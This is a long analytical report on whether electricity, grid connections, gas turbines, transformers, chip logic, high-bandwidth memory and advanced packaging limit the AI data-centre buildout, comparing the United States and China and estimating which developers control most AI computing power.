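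The IEA's number is lower partly because it is an estimate of what companies will manage to build, rather than what they want to build. The agency says that shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook". Its forecast is therefore not evidence that supply will keep up with demand.

### How a large site joins the grid

Until recently, a large electricity buyer could find a utility with spare capacity on its network and connect. McEntush (2026) writes in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* that almost any large new customer or power plant now requires a grid upgrade. Current flows along every connected path, so buying one plant's output does not reserve a route from that plant to the buyer's building. Someone has to work out how the new load will affect all the other lines.

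The procedure is roughly the same on every major American grid. The developer files a request to connect and joins a first-come, first-served queue, which costs little. When its turn comes, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new site attached, finds the lines and transformers that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer goes ahead, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes a second price. Once the developer signs an agreement, the utility starts building the upgrades, which it normally has to finish before the site can draw its full load.

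The delay is best documented for power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The paperwork for agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34.2 months, before any construction.

Operators spend much of their time on projects that will never be built. Developers often file the same project in several places, or file before they have a customer, and they later withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate later studies that assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a second study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already operating. Long waits encourage developers to file more speculative requests, which lengthen the waits further. The Texas queue of large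 customers, about 90% of it data centres, grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects of all kinds are waiting to connect, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* (2026).

Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else, and its utility, Dominion Energy, has quoted waits of up to seven years for the largest new sites. The steps above roughly account for this wait. If studies and negotiations take about three years, as they do for power plants, and a large transformer then takes four or five more to arrive, the total is seven or eight years. A utility can shorten the wait by ordering equipment before the studies end, but a new high-voltage line lengthens it because the utility needs land and permits along the whole route. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years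 for electricity*, gives five to 15 years for grid works, against one to three for the data centre. The projects planned in Northern Virginia would need far more power than its grid can support at peak demand, and the IEA expects companies never to build some of them.

Some companies tried to get round the queue by building next to an existing power plant. McEntush, who writes for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes two cases. Amazon bought a campus beside a nuclear plant at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, but federal regulators rejected the plan to send it more power directly, after utilities argued that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs. Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant at Freestone, on condition that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of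 a call from ERCOT. Being next to a plant did not exempt the campus from the grid's rules, but promising to draw less from the grid when asked helped it get a connection.

Grid operators could offer that bargain much more widely. They design their networks for a few peak hours a year, and half the time in 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused. ERCOT lets new power plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when the network is full, which is a large part of why its queue for plants moves faster than others. Elsewhere, 87% of requested capacity is for slower, guaranteed connections, because plants without a guarantee can't earn payments for being available at the peak. Works in Progress also proposes replacing the queue with an auction, in which developers who intend to build would outbid those who are only holding a place. Several operators have created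 fast lanes for important projects, but they choose the projects by their own scoring.

### Transformers, turbines and fuel

Equipment shortages lengthen the wait even for developers with permission to connect to the grid. According to *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), from New York University's development research institute (NYU DRI), a transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive before the AI boom and four or five years by 2026. China is the largest producer of transformers, switchgear and substations, so American companies depend on a rival for some of the parts they need. A developer can finish a data centre in two years only if the transformer was ordered well before the site was chosen. The largest companies can afford to order that early, but smaller ones generally can't.

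Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. If turbine makers had been producing exactly what customers ordered in 2024 and could not expand, the 2025 orders would take 1.7 years to fill, and each further year of orders at that level would add another 0.7 years to the wait. Makers are expanding, but turbine blades are another bottleneck.

American developers have planned far more gas plants than they are likely to build. TRT Haber's *Veri merkezleri 2030'a kadar yüzde 70 daha fazla karbon emisyonu yaratacak* (2026) reports that in August 2026 about 180 GW of proposed gas plants were linked to US data centres, almost as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. Canada had 11 GW of such proposals and the rest of the world 4 GW. Earlier that year the IEA estimated that on-site gas plants might supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres worldwide by 2030, at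 most about a seventh of the American plans.

Fuel looks like the least serious of the four shortages in the United States, though it matters more elsewhere. The war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets in 2026 and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Josh You of Epoch AI thought in April that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas passes, would probably not derail the building of AI data centres. He thought it could slow their expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

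A rough calculation supports him for sites that can get gas. Suppose an on-site turbine burns 9 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas for each megawatt-hour, at a price of $4 per million BTU. Fuel then costs $36 per megawatt-hour, or about $315 million a year for one gigawatt. If the price of gas doubled, the extra fuel cost each year would be about 1% of the cost of a $32 billion campus.

### Why Epoch AI's researchers think power will not be the limit

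The case begins with Ostrovsky's point that energy is cheap compared with hardware. The figures below are rough estimates of the two costs for one gigawatt, based on the cost of the Abilene campus in Texas. They assume that the owner spreads the whole cost over five years and runs the site at full load.

| For one gigawatt | Cost |
|---|---|
| Campus with its chips | $32 billion once, or $6.4 billion a year |
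| Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.7 billion a year |
| Electricity at 16 cents, the average household price | $1.4 billion a year |

Electricity is about 10% of the total yearly cost at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and 18% at 16 cents. Waiting a year costs far more than paying the higher price. If the chips are already in a warehouse, the owner loses a fifth of their useful life, or about $6.4 billion, enough to cover the difference between the two electricity prices for nine years. A company that has not yet bought the chips loses only the profit it would have made, which is harder to estimate but was probably substantial given the strong demand in 2026. This is why companies accept generators that cost more to run and that they may later keep only as a backup.

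Ostrovsky adds that American power generation has not grown for decades because demand has not grown. Electricity prices after inflation have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, but they would have risen if the country had been unable to build the power plants it needed. He expects supply to grow with demand, and thinks the United States will "probably" raise production fast enough even if AI data centres reach 100 GW. For comparison, all American industry used 120 GW on average in 2025.

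The argument is stronger for a single company than for the whole industry. One developer can outbid another for a turbine, but if factories have sold their output for years ahead, a higher bid only changes who gets it. The total supply stays the same until the factories expand. AI companies may still get the turbines they need, because few other customers lose as much by waiting. Utilities that need the same turbines and transformers for ordinary customers would then wait longer, which would give opponents of data centres a better reason to object.

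### Gas, batteries, solar and flexible use

The best-known example of a company paying to get power sooner is xAI's first data centre in Memphis. When the site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, which it planned to keep as a backup once the utility had upgraded the connection. xAI built the site in 122 days and opened it with 140 MW. Colossus 2 also relied largely on turbines at first. The Memphis turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, spiked in nearby districts after the turbines arrived.

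Other companies have put converted jet engines on their sites. Gas-burning piston engines are another option. They come from different factories, so buyers don't have to wait for the turbine makers. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering some form of off-grid power, to open sooner or to be more reliable.

On-site power is harder to run than a grid connection because there is no other supply to fill the gap when a generator fails. An AI site's load can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its load. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, the 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators needed for a one-gigawatt site would cost $3.3 to $4.3 billion, adding 10 to 13% to the Abilene price. That is less than the cost of leaving a finished campus idle for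 a year.

Scale is a bigger obstacle to on-site gas than price. The IEA found by satellite that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects. Even its highest projection for on-site gas, 27 GW in 2030, would cover less than a third of the AI capacity it expects the world to add by then. The agency is also not convinced that on-site gas is faster for large numbers of sites, because they would all need turbines from the same factories.

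Batteries handle the sudden swings well, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. They are less suited to replacing a power plant through the night. A one-gigawatt site needs 14 gigawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour night, which takes 3.5 GW of batteries if each can discharge for four hours. It would also need about 4 GW of solar panels, assuming they average a quarter of their peak output, and more for cloudy weeks. Solar and batteries can be built quickly, though. On the Texas grid, peak solar output rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW in under five years, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. They can also make a limited supply of gas last longer, because gas plants can shut down while the sun shines.

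Flexible use needs the least new equipment. According to Ostrovsky, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. That is three-quarters of the demand he projects for 2030. The cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half load, and would leave about $16 million worth of the gigawatt campus in the table unused each year. It costs so little because it falls in the hours when the grid is most strained.

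Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A training run that loses half its chips for an afternoon may have to pause, and chatbot customers expect answers during a heatwave. Until recently, grid operators also gave developers little credit for offering flexibility. The 76 GW is a national total, and some of it is in places where nobody wants to build. Still, the Freestone approval shows that a Texas regulator will grant a connection in exchange for flexibility, and the IEA recommends that other countries do the same. If many grids follow, the case that electricity is not the first limit becomes much stronger, even without new power plants.

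### The United States and China

China and the United States differ most in generation. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow 5.5% in China in 2026 and close to 2% in the United States. China already uses more than 10,000 TWh a year, so its increase is about 550 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The American increase is 80 to 90 TWh. Chinese utilities that plan for growth on this scale can take on a gigawatt data-centre campus as one more customer. American consumption was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, so utilities, regulators and equipment suppliers had little reason to prepare for demand on the present scale.

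The comparison makes China's position look stronger than it is in some respects. Most of its new electricity goes to factories and electric cars. The IEA expects coal to supply about half of the power for China's AI data centres in 2030, and gas to supply about 60% for American ones. Claims about building speed are also an unreliable guide. According to *The Real AI Bottleneck*, by rokosbas, Huang told an audience in late 2025 that an American AI data centre takes about three years from breaking ground, while the Chinese can put up a hospital in a weekend. He sells chips in both countries and was speaking for effect. Several of the large American campuses that Epoch AI tracks reached a gigawatt in less than two years.

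Abundant power helps Chinese developers use inferior chips. A chip that does half as much work per watt needs twice the electricity for the same result, which is easier to supply in a country that adds 550 TWh a year. Extra power doesn't help developers who can't get enough chips of any kind, so the binding constraint in China is probably different from the one in the United States.

### Evidence that would settle it

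Finished chips waiting for electricity would be the clearest evidence that power had become the limit. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, from internal emails, that Amazon was storing some Nvidia systems in warehouses until the power for them was ready (summarised in Singh, 2026, *What are dark GPUs*). Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion every month after that. At the Abilene price, which includes the buildings, $3 billion of racks would fill at least 90 MW of new capacity each month, so even a short delay in power leaves a lot of hardware in storage.

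The report is good evidence of a shortage at some of Amazon's sites and weak evidence about the industry. It does not give the share of Amazon's chips that were idle or how long they waited. Some idle stock is normal, since chips are installed at least a few months after they are sold. A company could show that power caused the delay only by publishing how many chips it had in storage, how many months they had been there, and whether each batch was waiting for electricity, cooling or the building itself. Power would be the binding constraint if storage time lengthened from one year to the next while chip deliveries kept rising.

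It is easier to compare the gigawatts running with the gigawatts planned, because satellite images and grid filings are public. In April 2026, only 0.3 GW of OpenAI's Stargate programme was running, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029. That gap alone proves little, since most of the sites were not due yet and developers drop projects for many reasons. The project-by-project record needed to show the effect of local refusals would also help here, if it separated sites with their own generators from sites that waited for the grid. If the sites with generators open on time and the others are years late, Epoch AI's researchers are right that developers can pay to avoid the grid queue. If both are late, the bottleneck has moved from grid connections to turbine manufacturing.

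If chip production keeps growing at its current rate, AI chips will need more power within a few years than the IEA's forecast implies. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 GW. The total computing capacity of AI chips has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, while computing per watt improves by 30 to 40% a year, so the power they need grows about 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. At that pace they would need 80 to 100 GW at the end of 2027 and 130 to 175 GW a year later. The IEA's forecast implies roughly 120 to 140 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, including what already exists, and chips on the current trend would reach that level in 2028 or early 2029. Unless chip production slows, companies will by then have to find more power than the IEA expects or leave a growing share of their chips switched off.

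## Can chip and memory production keep up?

An AI chip needs a logic die (the processor), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Each comes from a different kind of factory, and the scarcest of the three limits how many chips the industry can finish.

### Three kinds of factory

A logic die starts as part of a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. Machines print and etch circuits onto the wafer layer by layer. The factory then cuts it into dozens of dies, of which typically 50 to 85% work. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), although the label no longer matches the size of any particular feature. Nvidia's chips of 2024 and 2025 used a variant of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm.

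HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. A DRAM die stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. To make HBM, the manufacturer stacks several of these dies and runs vertical connections through them, so that far more data can leave the stack at once.

Packaging attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks to an interposer, the thin silicon layer in TSMC's CoWoS process. If this step fails, the factory has to throw away the dies and memory already attached.

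Spare capacity in one kind of factory does little to relieve a shortage in another. A logic line makes fast transistors under many layers of wiring, a DRAM line makes capacitors, and a packaging line bonds and tests finished chips. Manufacturers can more easily convert lines within each kind. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, and memory makers are switching ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

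### Counting components from chip sales

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or how much memory they use. Epoch AI worked it out from sales for the four largest American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It estimated how many chips of each type they sold, mostly from revenue, and multiplied by what each chip contains. For memory the formula is

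HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that work

Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If HBM costs $12 a gigabyte and 95% of packages work, making a million working B300s would take about $3.6 billion of HBM, a tenth of the $35 billion world HBM market in 2025.

Epoch AI then shifted this demand back from the date of sale to when the parts were used, about eight weeks earlier for memory and packaging and about ten weeks earlier for logic dies. It also added chips that companies had built but not sold, and divided the total by world supply. To estimate logic supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, then scaled up the result to account for TSMC's share of about 90%. For memory, it combined manufacturers' revenue with estimates of their market shares. TSMC does not publish its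 packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used analysts' year-end estimates and assumed steady growth between them.

Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Its fuller methodology gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for advanced logic, perhaps partly because it assumes a different delay between making a logic die and selling the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. The two estimates for Google's chips in 2025 are further apart, at 81,000 and 96,000.

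AI chip designers' share of supply shows how much more they could get by outbidding other buyers, but a high share doesn't prove there is a shortage. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so these designers would buy most of it even if there were too much. They could still outbid makers of phones and computers for logic wafers, but there was almost nobody left to outbid for packaging and HBM.

### From packaging to memory

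The quarterly figures show the tightest point moving during 2025.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of packaging | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging bottleneck eased because TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. TSMC can add packaging lines fairly quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports waits of seven to nine months for the equipment, compared with the 12 to 18 months ASML needs for its machines.

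HBM supply tightened because newer chips carry much more of this memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, the H200 has 141 GB, and the B300 has about twice as much as the H200. The low HBM share in late 2024 also reflects Chinese companies stockpiling before American export controls took effect that December.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. In the worst case, the error ranges for the two dates overlap slightly. HBM spending grew from $12 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. Much of that increase came from designers putting more memory in each chip, so the cost share alone doesn't show that memory was scarce.

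Prices and contracts are better evidence of whether memory production is keeping up. DRAM prices at the end of 2026 will be five times their 2024 level, according to a JP Morgan report cited in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. By October 2026, Samsung had sold all the HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its third-quarter revenue, a margin that would be very hard to achieve if customers could buy elsewhere.

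The supply of packaging tightened again in 2026, and the memory shortage did not ease. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that capacity for TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes was also short by September.

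Judged by price, memory is still the scarcest part. TSMC may raise CoWoS prices by up to 20% and advanced wafer prices by 5 to 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, whereas DRAM prices have risen fivefold. But TSMC deliberately holds its prices down. Wei told analysts that his customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. TSMC instead chooses which customers get scarce capacity, so its prices understate the shortage.

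### Other buyers of memory

HBM and standard DRAM compete for the same wafers. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte. Each extra gigabyte of HBM for an AI chip therefore uses capacity that could have made about three gigabytes of DRAM for phones, computers or ordinary servers.

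A Samsung executive expects HBM to account for nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. If those shares refer to wafers, a factory that processes 100 wafers a month in both years would cut ordinary memory from 80 wafers to about 70, while its HBM output would rise by about half. Its total output in gigabytes would fall by about 8%, because a wafer of HBM yields fewer gigabytes than a wafer of ordinary memory.

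The effects have already reached consumers. Engadget reports that Nvidia's top graphics card for home computers, which went on sale in January 2025 at a suggested $1,999, now costs almost $5,000 more. Sales of personal computers have fallen, and Micron has stopped selling memory directly to consumers. Samsung expects world smartphone shipments to drop by more than 10% in 2026.

Large buyers have responded by booking capacity years ahead. Samsung has long-term agreements with ten big customers covering 60 to 70% of its capacity, and makers of phones, car electronics and network equipment are now seeking such deals too. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix has contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Smaller companies without contracts have to compete for the rest, probably at higher prices.

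### What the producers are building

Memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said 2027 would probably be the "worst year" (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028, and Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in both years than in 2026.

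Memory makers profit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because buyers who fear a shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. But the companies' reasons for predicting a shortage are plausible. Samsung points out that the next generations of HBM need larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, so the same factory makes fewer of them.

New memory factories are not limited by money, since memory makers are spending cautiously compared with their profits. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) in 2026, roughly half the operating profit it made in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return a total of 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on its stake in another memory company. Samsung will raise investment by 62% to $63 billion, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети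 през 2027 г*, but that too is less than its operating profit for the quarter. Spending plans may lag because profits have risen so quickly. The companies may also fear a glut like those that ended earlier booms, a risk that Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

TSMC invested $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is about half of its operating profit. Its investment budget for the year is $60 billion to $64 billion. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with four or five in the past.

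The table gives the main dates, which come from CNews, Dir.bg, Tom's Hardware, 张's *台积电法说会*, and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

| Company | What is due | When |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Mass production of HBM4E | First half of 2027 |
| Samsung | More logic capacity at Taylor, Texas | 2027 |
| TSMC | Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
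| TSMC | An extra 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries | American-made interposers for CoWoS | First half of 2028 |
| SK Hynix | A new $13 billion memory plant | 2030 |

TSMC announced the extra Tainan factory in October 2026 and plans to start production there within about 20 months, though it may have prepared the site earlier. Epoch AI's essay on lead times allowed four to five years for a new cutting-edge factory. A manufacturer that already has the process, the staff and perhaps the land can evidently build much faster, which weakens the essay's argument about the largest clusters.

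Packaging has the clearest numbers. The table combines Epoch AI's year-end estimates with later ones from Chen, Tom's Hardware, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). All the figures are outsiders' estimates or unconfirmed reports.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
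| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–130,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 |
| 2028 | about 260,000 |

Packaging capacity should grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 in 2027, but by only 15 to 30% in 2028. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts demand of about 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily through the year, it will average between 145,000 and 179,000 wafers a month. Supply should therefore fall short of demand for most of 2027, but could catch up by the end of the year.

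Other companies can take some of the overflow. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, over five times as much as in 2026. Some of Amazon's chips are due to use Intel's packaging in the first half of 2027, and Google's in 2028. Wei said he welcomed the alternatives, since TSMC earns most of its money from making the dies.

Memory production is less likely to catch up. Some forecasters expect HBM to reach almost 40% of DRAM production by 2029. With HBM at 30% in 2027, its output would grow only about 15% a year, unless total DRAM output also rises quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Newer chips do more arithmetic but also have more memory, so chip output is unlikely to keep growing that fast if HBM output grows so slowly. A memory shortage would hurt inference more than training, because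 inference speed depends more on memory.

### ASML's machines

Memory and logic factories both depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print their finest circuits. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy what actually bottlenecks the AI buildout in 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary of a technology talk show, reports that ASML makes roughly 50 of these machines a year and that an advanced factory needs dozens.

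TSMC plans 13 advanced plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, though some will do packaging, which needs no EUV machines. If ten of the plants need roughly 24 machines each, TSMC alone would require about 240, or nearly five years of ASML's output at roughly 50 a year, leaving none for Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron or Intel.

The real limit is looser than this, because TSMC can reuse machines from older lines and ASML is expanding. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said that ASML had announced more EUV capacity for 2028 the day before, and TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottleneck to the company's expansion plans. By October, however, TSMC was describing equipment supply as tight, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

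Money does not solve the problem quickly. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines. As with gas turbines, such offers mostly change who gets the next machine, and a logic factory might have used any machine that SK Hynix gets earlier this way.

### Whether phones and computers can make room

If AI used only about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, AI chip designers could still multiply their output by outbidding phone and computer companies, without waiting for new factories. For this reason, Epoch AI called logic a softer constraint than HBM and packaging.

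The reply was sound for 2025, but AI companies are quickly using up the capacity they could take from other customers. The 12% covers 5 nm and 3 nm wafers together, and AI chips are moving to 3 nm. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder. Displacing every other customer would allow about two-thirds more AI wafers at the 2026 share, but only about a sixth more at the 2027 share.

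SemiAnalysis also calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers that phones use could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. If each chip carried as much HBM as a B300, together they would need about 200 million GB. Making that much HBM would use the wafer capacity for about 600 million GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 75 million phones with 8 GB each.

Making fewer phones frees memory as well as logic, which helps the optimistic case. A 10% fall in world shipments means more than 100 million fewer phones, and the DRAM saved would be enough for the extra Rubin chips. But this fall is already happening, and data centres have probably taken much of the memory. Manufacturers would also have to stack the DRAM into HBM and package it, and packaging capacity is short too.

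However, high prices for ordinary memory may lead manufacturers to favor it over HBM. Engadget reports that HBM sells for only about 30% more than ordinary DRAM. If that premium is per gigabyte, a wafer of ordinary DRAM earns more than twice as much as a wafer of HBM. Manufacturers would then have good reason to keep serving phone and computer makers once their HBM contracts end, unless AI companies paid much more.

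So far, phone makers have not cut back at TSMC. Its smartphone revenue rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, although phones' share of sales slipped as AI sales grew faster. Part of the rise may come from phone makers moving to the more expensive 2 nm process, which would free some 3 nm lines.

### Concentration in Taiwan

A shortage slows growth gradually, but a war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of it at once. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, mostly there, and does most of the packaging. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 86% of the high-end AI chips that data centres buy in 2027.

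If production stopped, existing chips would keep working, but new ones would run out quickly because Nvidia holds little stock. In January 2026 it held finished goods that had cost $8.8 billion to make. Perhaps $4 billion of that was current AI chips, and the rest was other products and older chips awaiting sale to China. Nvidia was using about $13 billion of components a quarter, so its stock of current AI chips would have lasted about a month.

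If the world's AI computing capacity stopped growing instead of growing 2.3-fold a year, it would be 43% of its expected level after one year and 19% after two. Samsung and Intel could not fill the gap soon. Wei says that moving a product to another manufacturer takes about five years, because the designer has to adapt the chip to a new process, test it and wait for capacity. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but no designer of advanced chips has moved its main AI chip quickly.

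TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona and is considering Texas. This will help less than the sum suggests, at least for some years, because more than two-thirds of the plants it plans are in Taiwan and it has given no schedule for the latest $100 billion. AsiaAI.FYI notes that some Arizona wafers may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, in which case a blockade of Taiwan would stop those chips too. Memory has a similar weakness in South Korea, since two companies there supply most high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

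Production figures don't show how likely the chip industry is to lose its main factories in Taiwan, which could happen even while it is meeting every order. A more useful figure is the share of AI chips that companies could make entirely outside Taiwan, from wafer to finished package. That share will stay small until the packaging plants in Arizona open.

### Yearly figures that would show the shortage easing

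Six figures, checked once a year, would show whether supply was catching up.

| Figure | Recent level | Sign that the shortage is easing |
|---|---|---|
| HBM sold ahead | Samsung's whole 2027 output of HBM4, by October 2026 | Makers still have next year's HBM to sell in the autumn |
| DRAM price | About five times the 2024 level | It falls while output rises |
| Four designers' share of HBM | 97% in late 2025 | It falls while their chip sales rise |
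| CoWoS capacity at year-end | 90,000–130,000 wafers a month in 2026 | It exceeds the next year's average demand |
| AI's share of 3 nm output | Just under 60% in 2026 | It stays well below the 86% forecast for 2027 |
| EUV machines made | Roughly 50 a year | ASML delivers many more, to memory makers as well |

Falling memory prices alone would not show that production had caught up, because a collapse in demand could also end the shortage. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year value by late October, as investors worried about delays to data centres and low returns on AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's exports could fall by as much as $100 billion if large American technology companies cut back. In that case memory would become cheap and plentiful while AI computing grew more slowly, so two of the signs in the table require output or sales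 to rise at the same time. Since SK Hynix's new plant is not due until 2030, a sharp fall in memory prices before 2028 would more likely come from weaker demand than from new factories.

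## Who can get computing power, and who can pay for it?

Chip factories sell their output far ahead, so the companies that place the largest and earliest orders get most of the chips. Nvidia's top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

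### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, usually under multi-year contracts. The table gives Epoch AI's rough estimates of how much computing power the five best-supplied developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | Google |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Rented from Microsoft and others |
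| Anthropic | more than 1 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are based on the assumption that each lab gets about half of its parent's chips. The other chips serve cloud customers or are used to select the posts and advertisements people see. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. Smaller model developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in biology, robotics and image generation probably used much of the rest.

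That remainder is shrinking as the leading developers sign more contracts. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google and began renting from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. It is also paying xAI up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus and part of Colossus 2. Its compute deals over 11 months came to $517 billion, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

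Small companies and universities mostly have to pay the hourly market price for whatever computing power is left. In mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 100 chips would cost a university group $2.4 million a year. A training run of 1e26 FLOP, at 30% of the chips' peak speed, would take 93 million chip-hours and cost about $250 million. Academics who depend on grants can study existing models and test ideas at small scale, but they can't train a frontier model.

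Good data can make up for some of the difference in computing power. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built the smaller model with carefully selected training data. The result may not hold on other benchmarks, however, and the smaller model had the advantage of coming later.

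Computing power is as unequally divided among countries as among companies. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a different dataset, which records who owns the chips, and puts China's current share at 11%, measured in gigawatts. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so China's share should be higher in gigawatts than in computing power. The 11% figure is probably lower because the two datasets cover different things.

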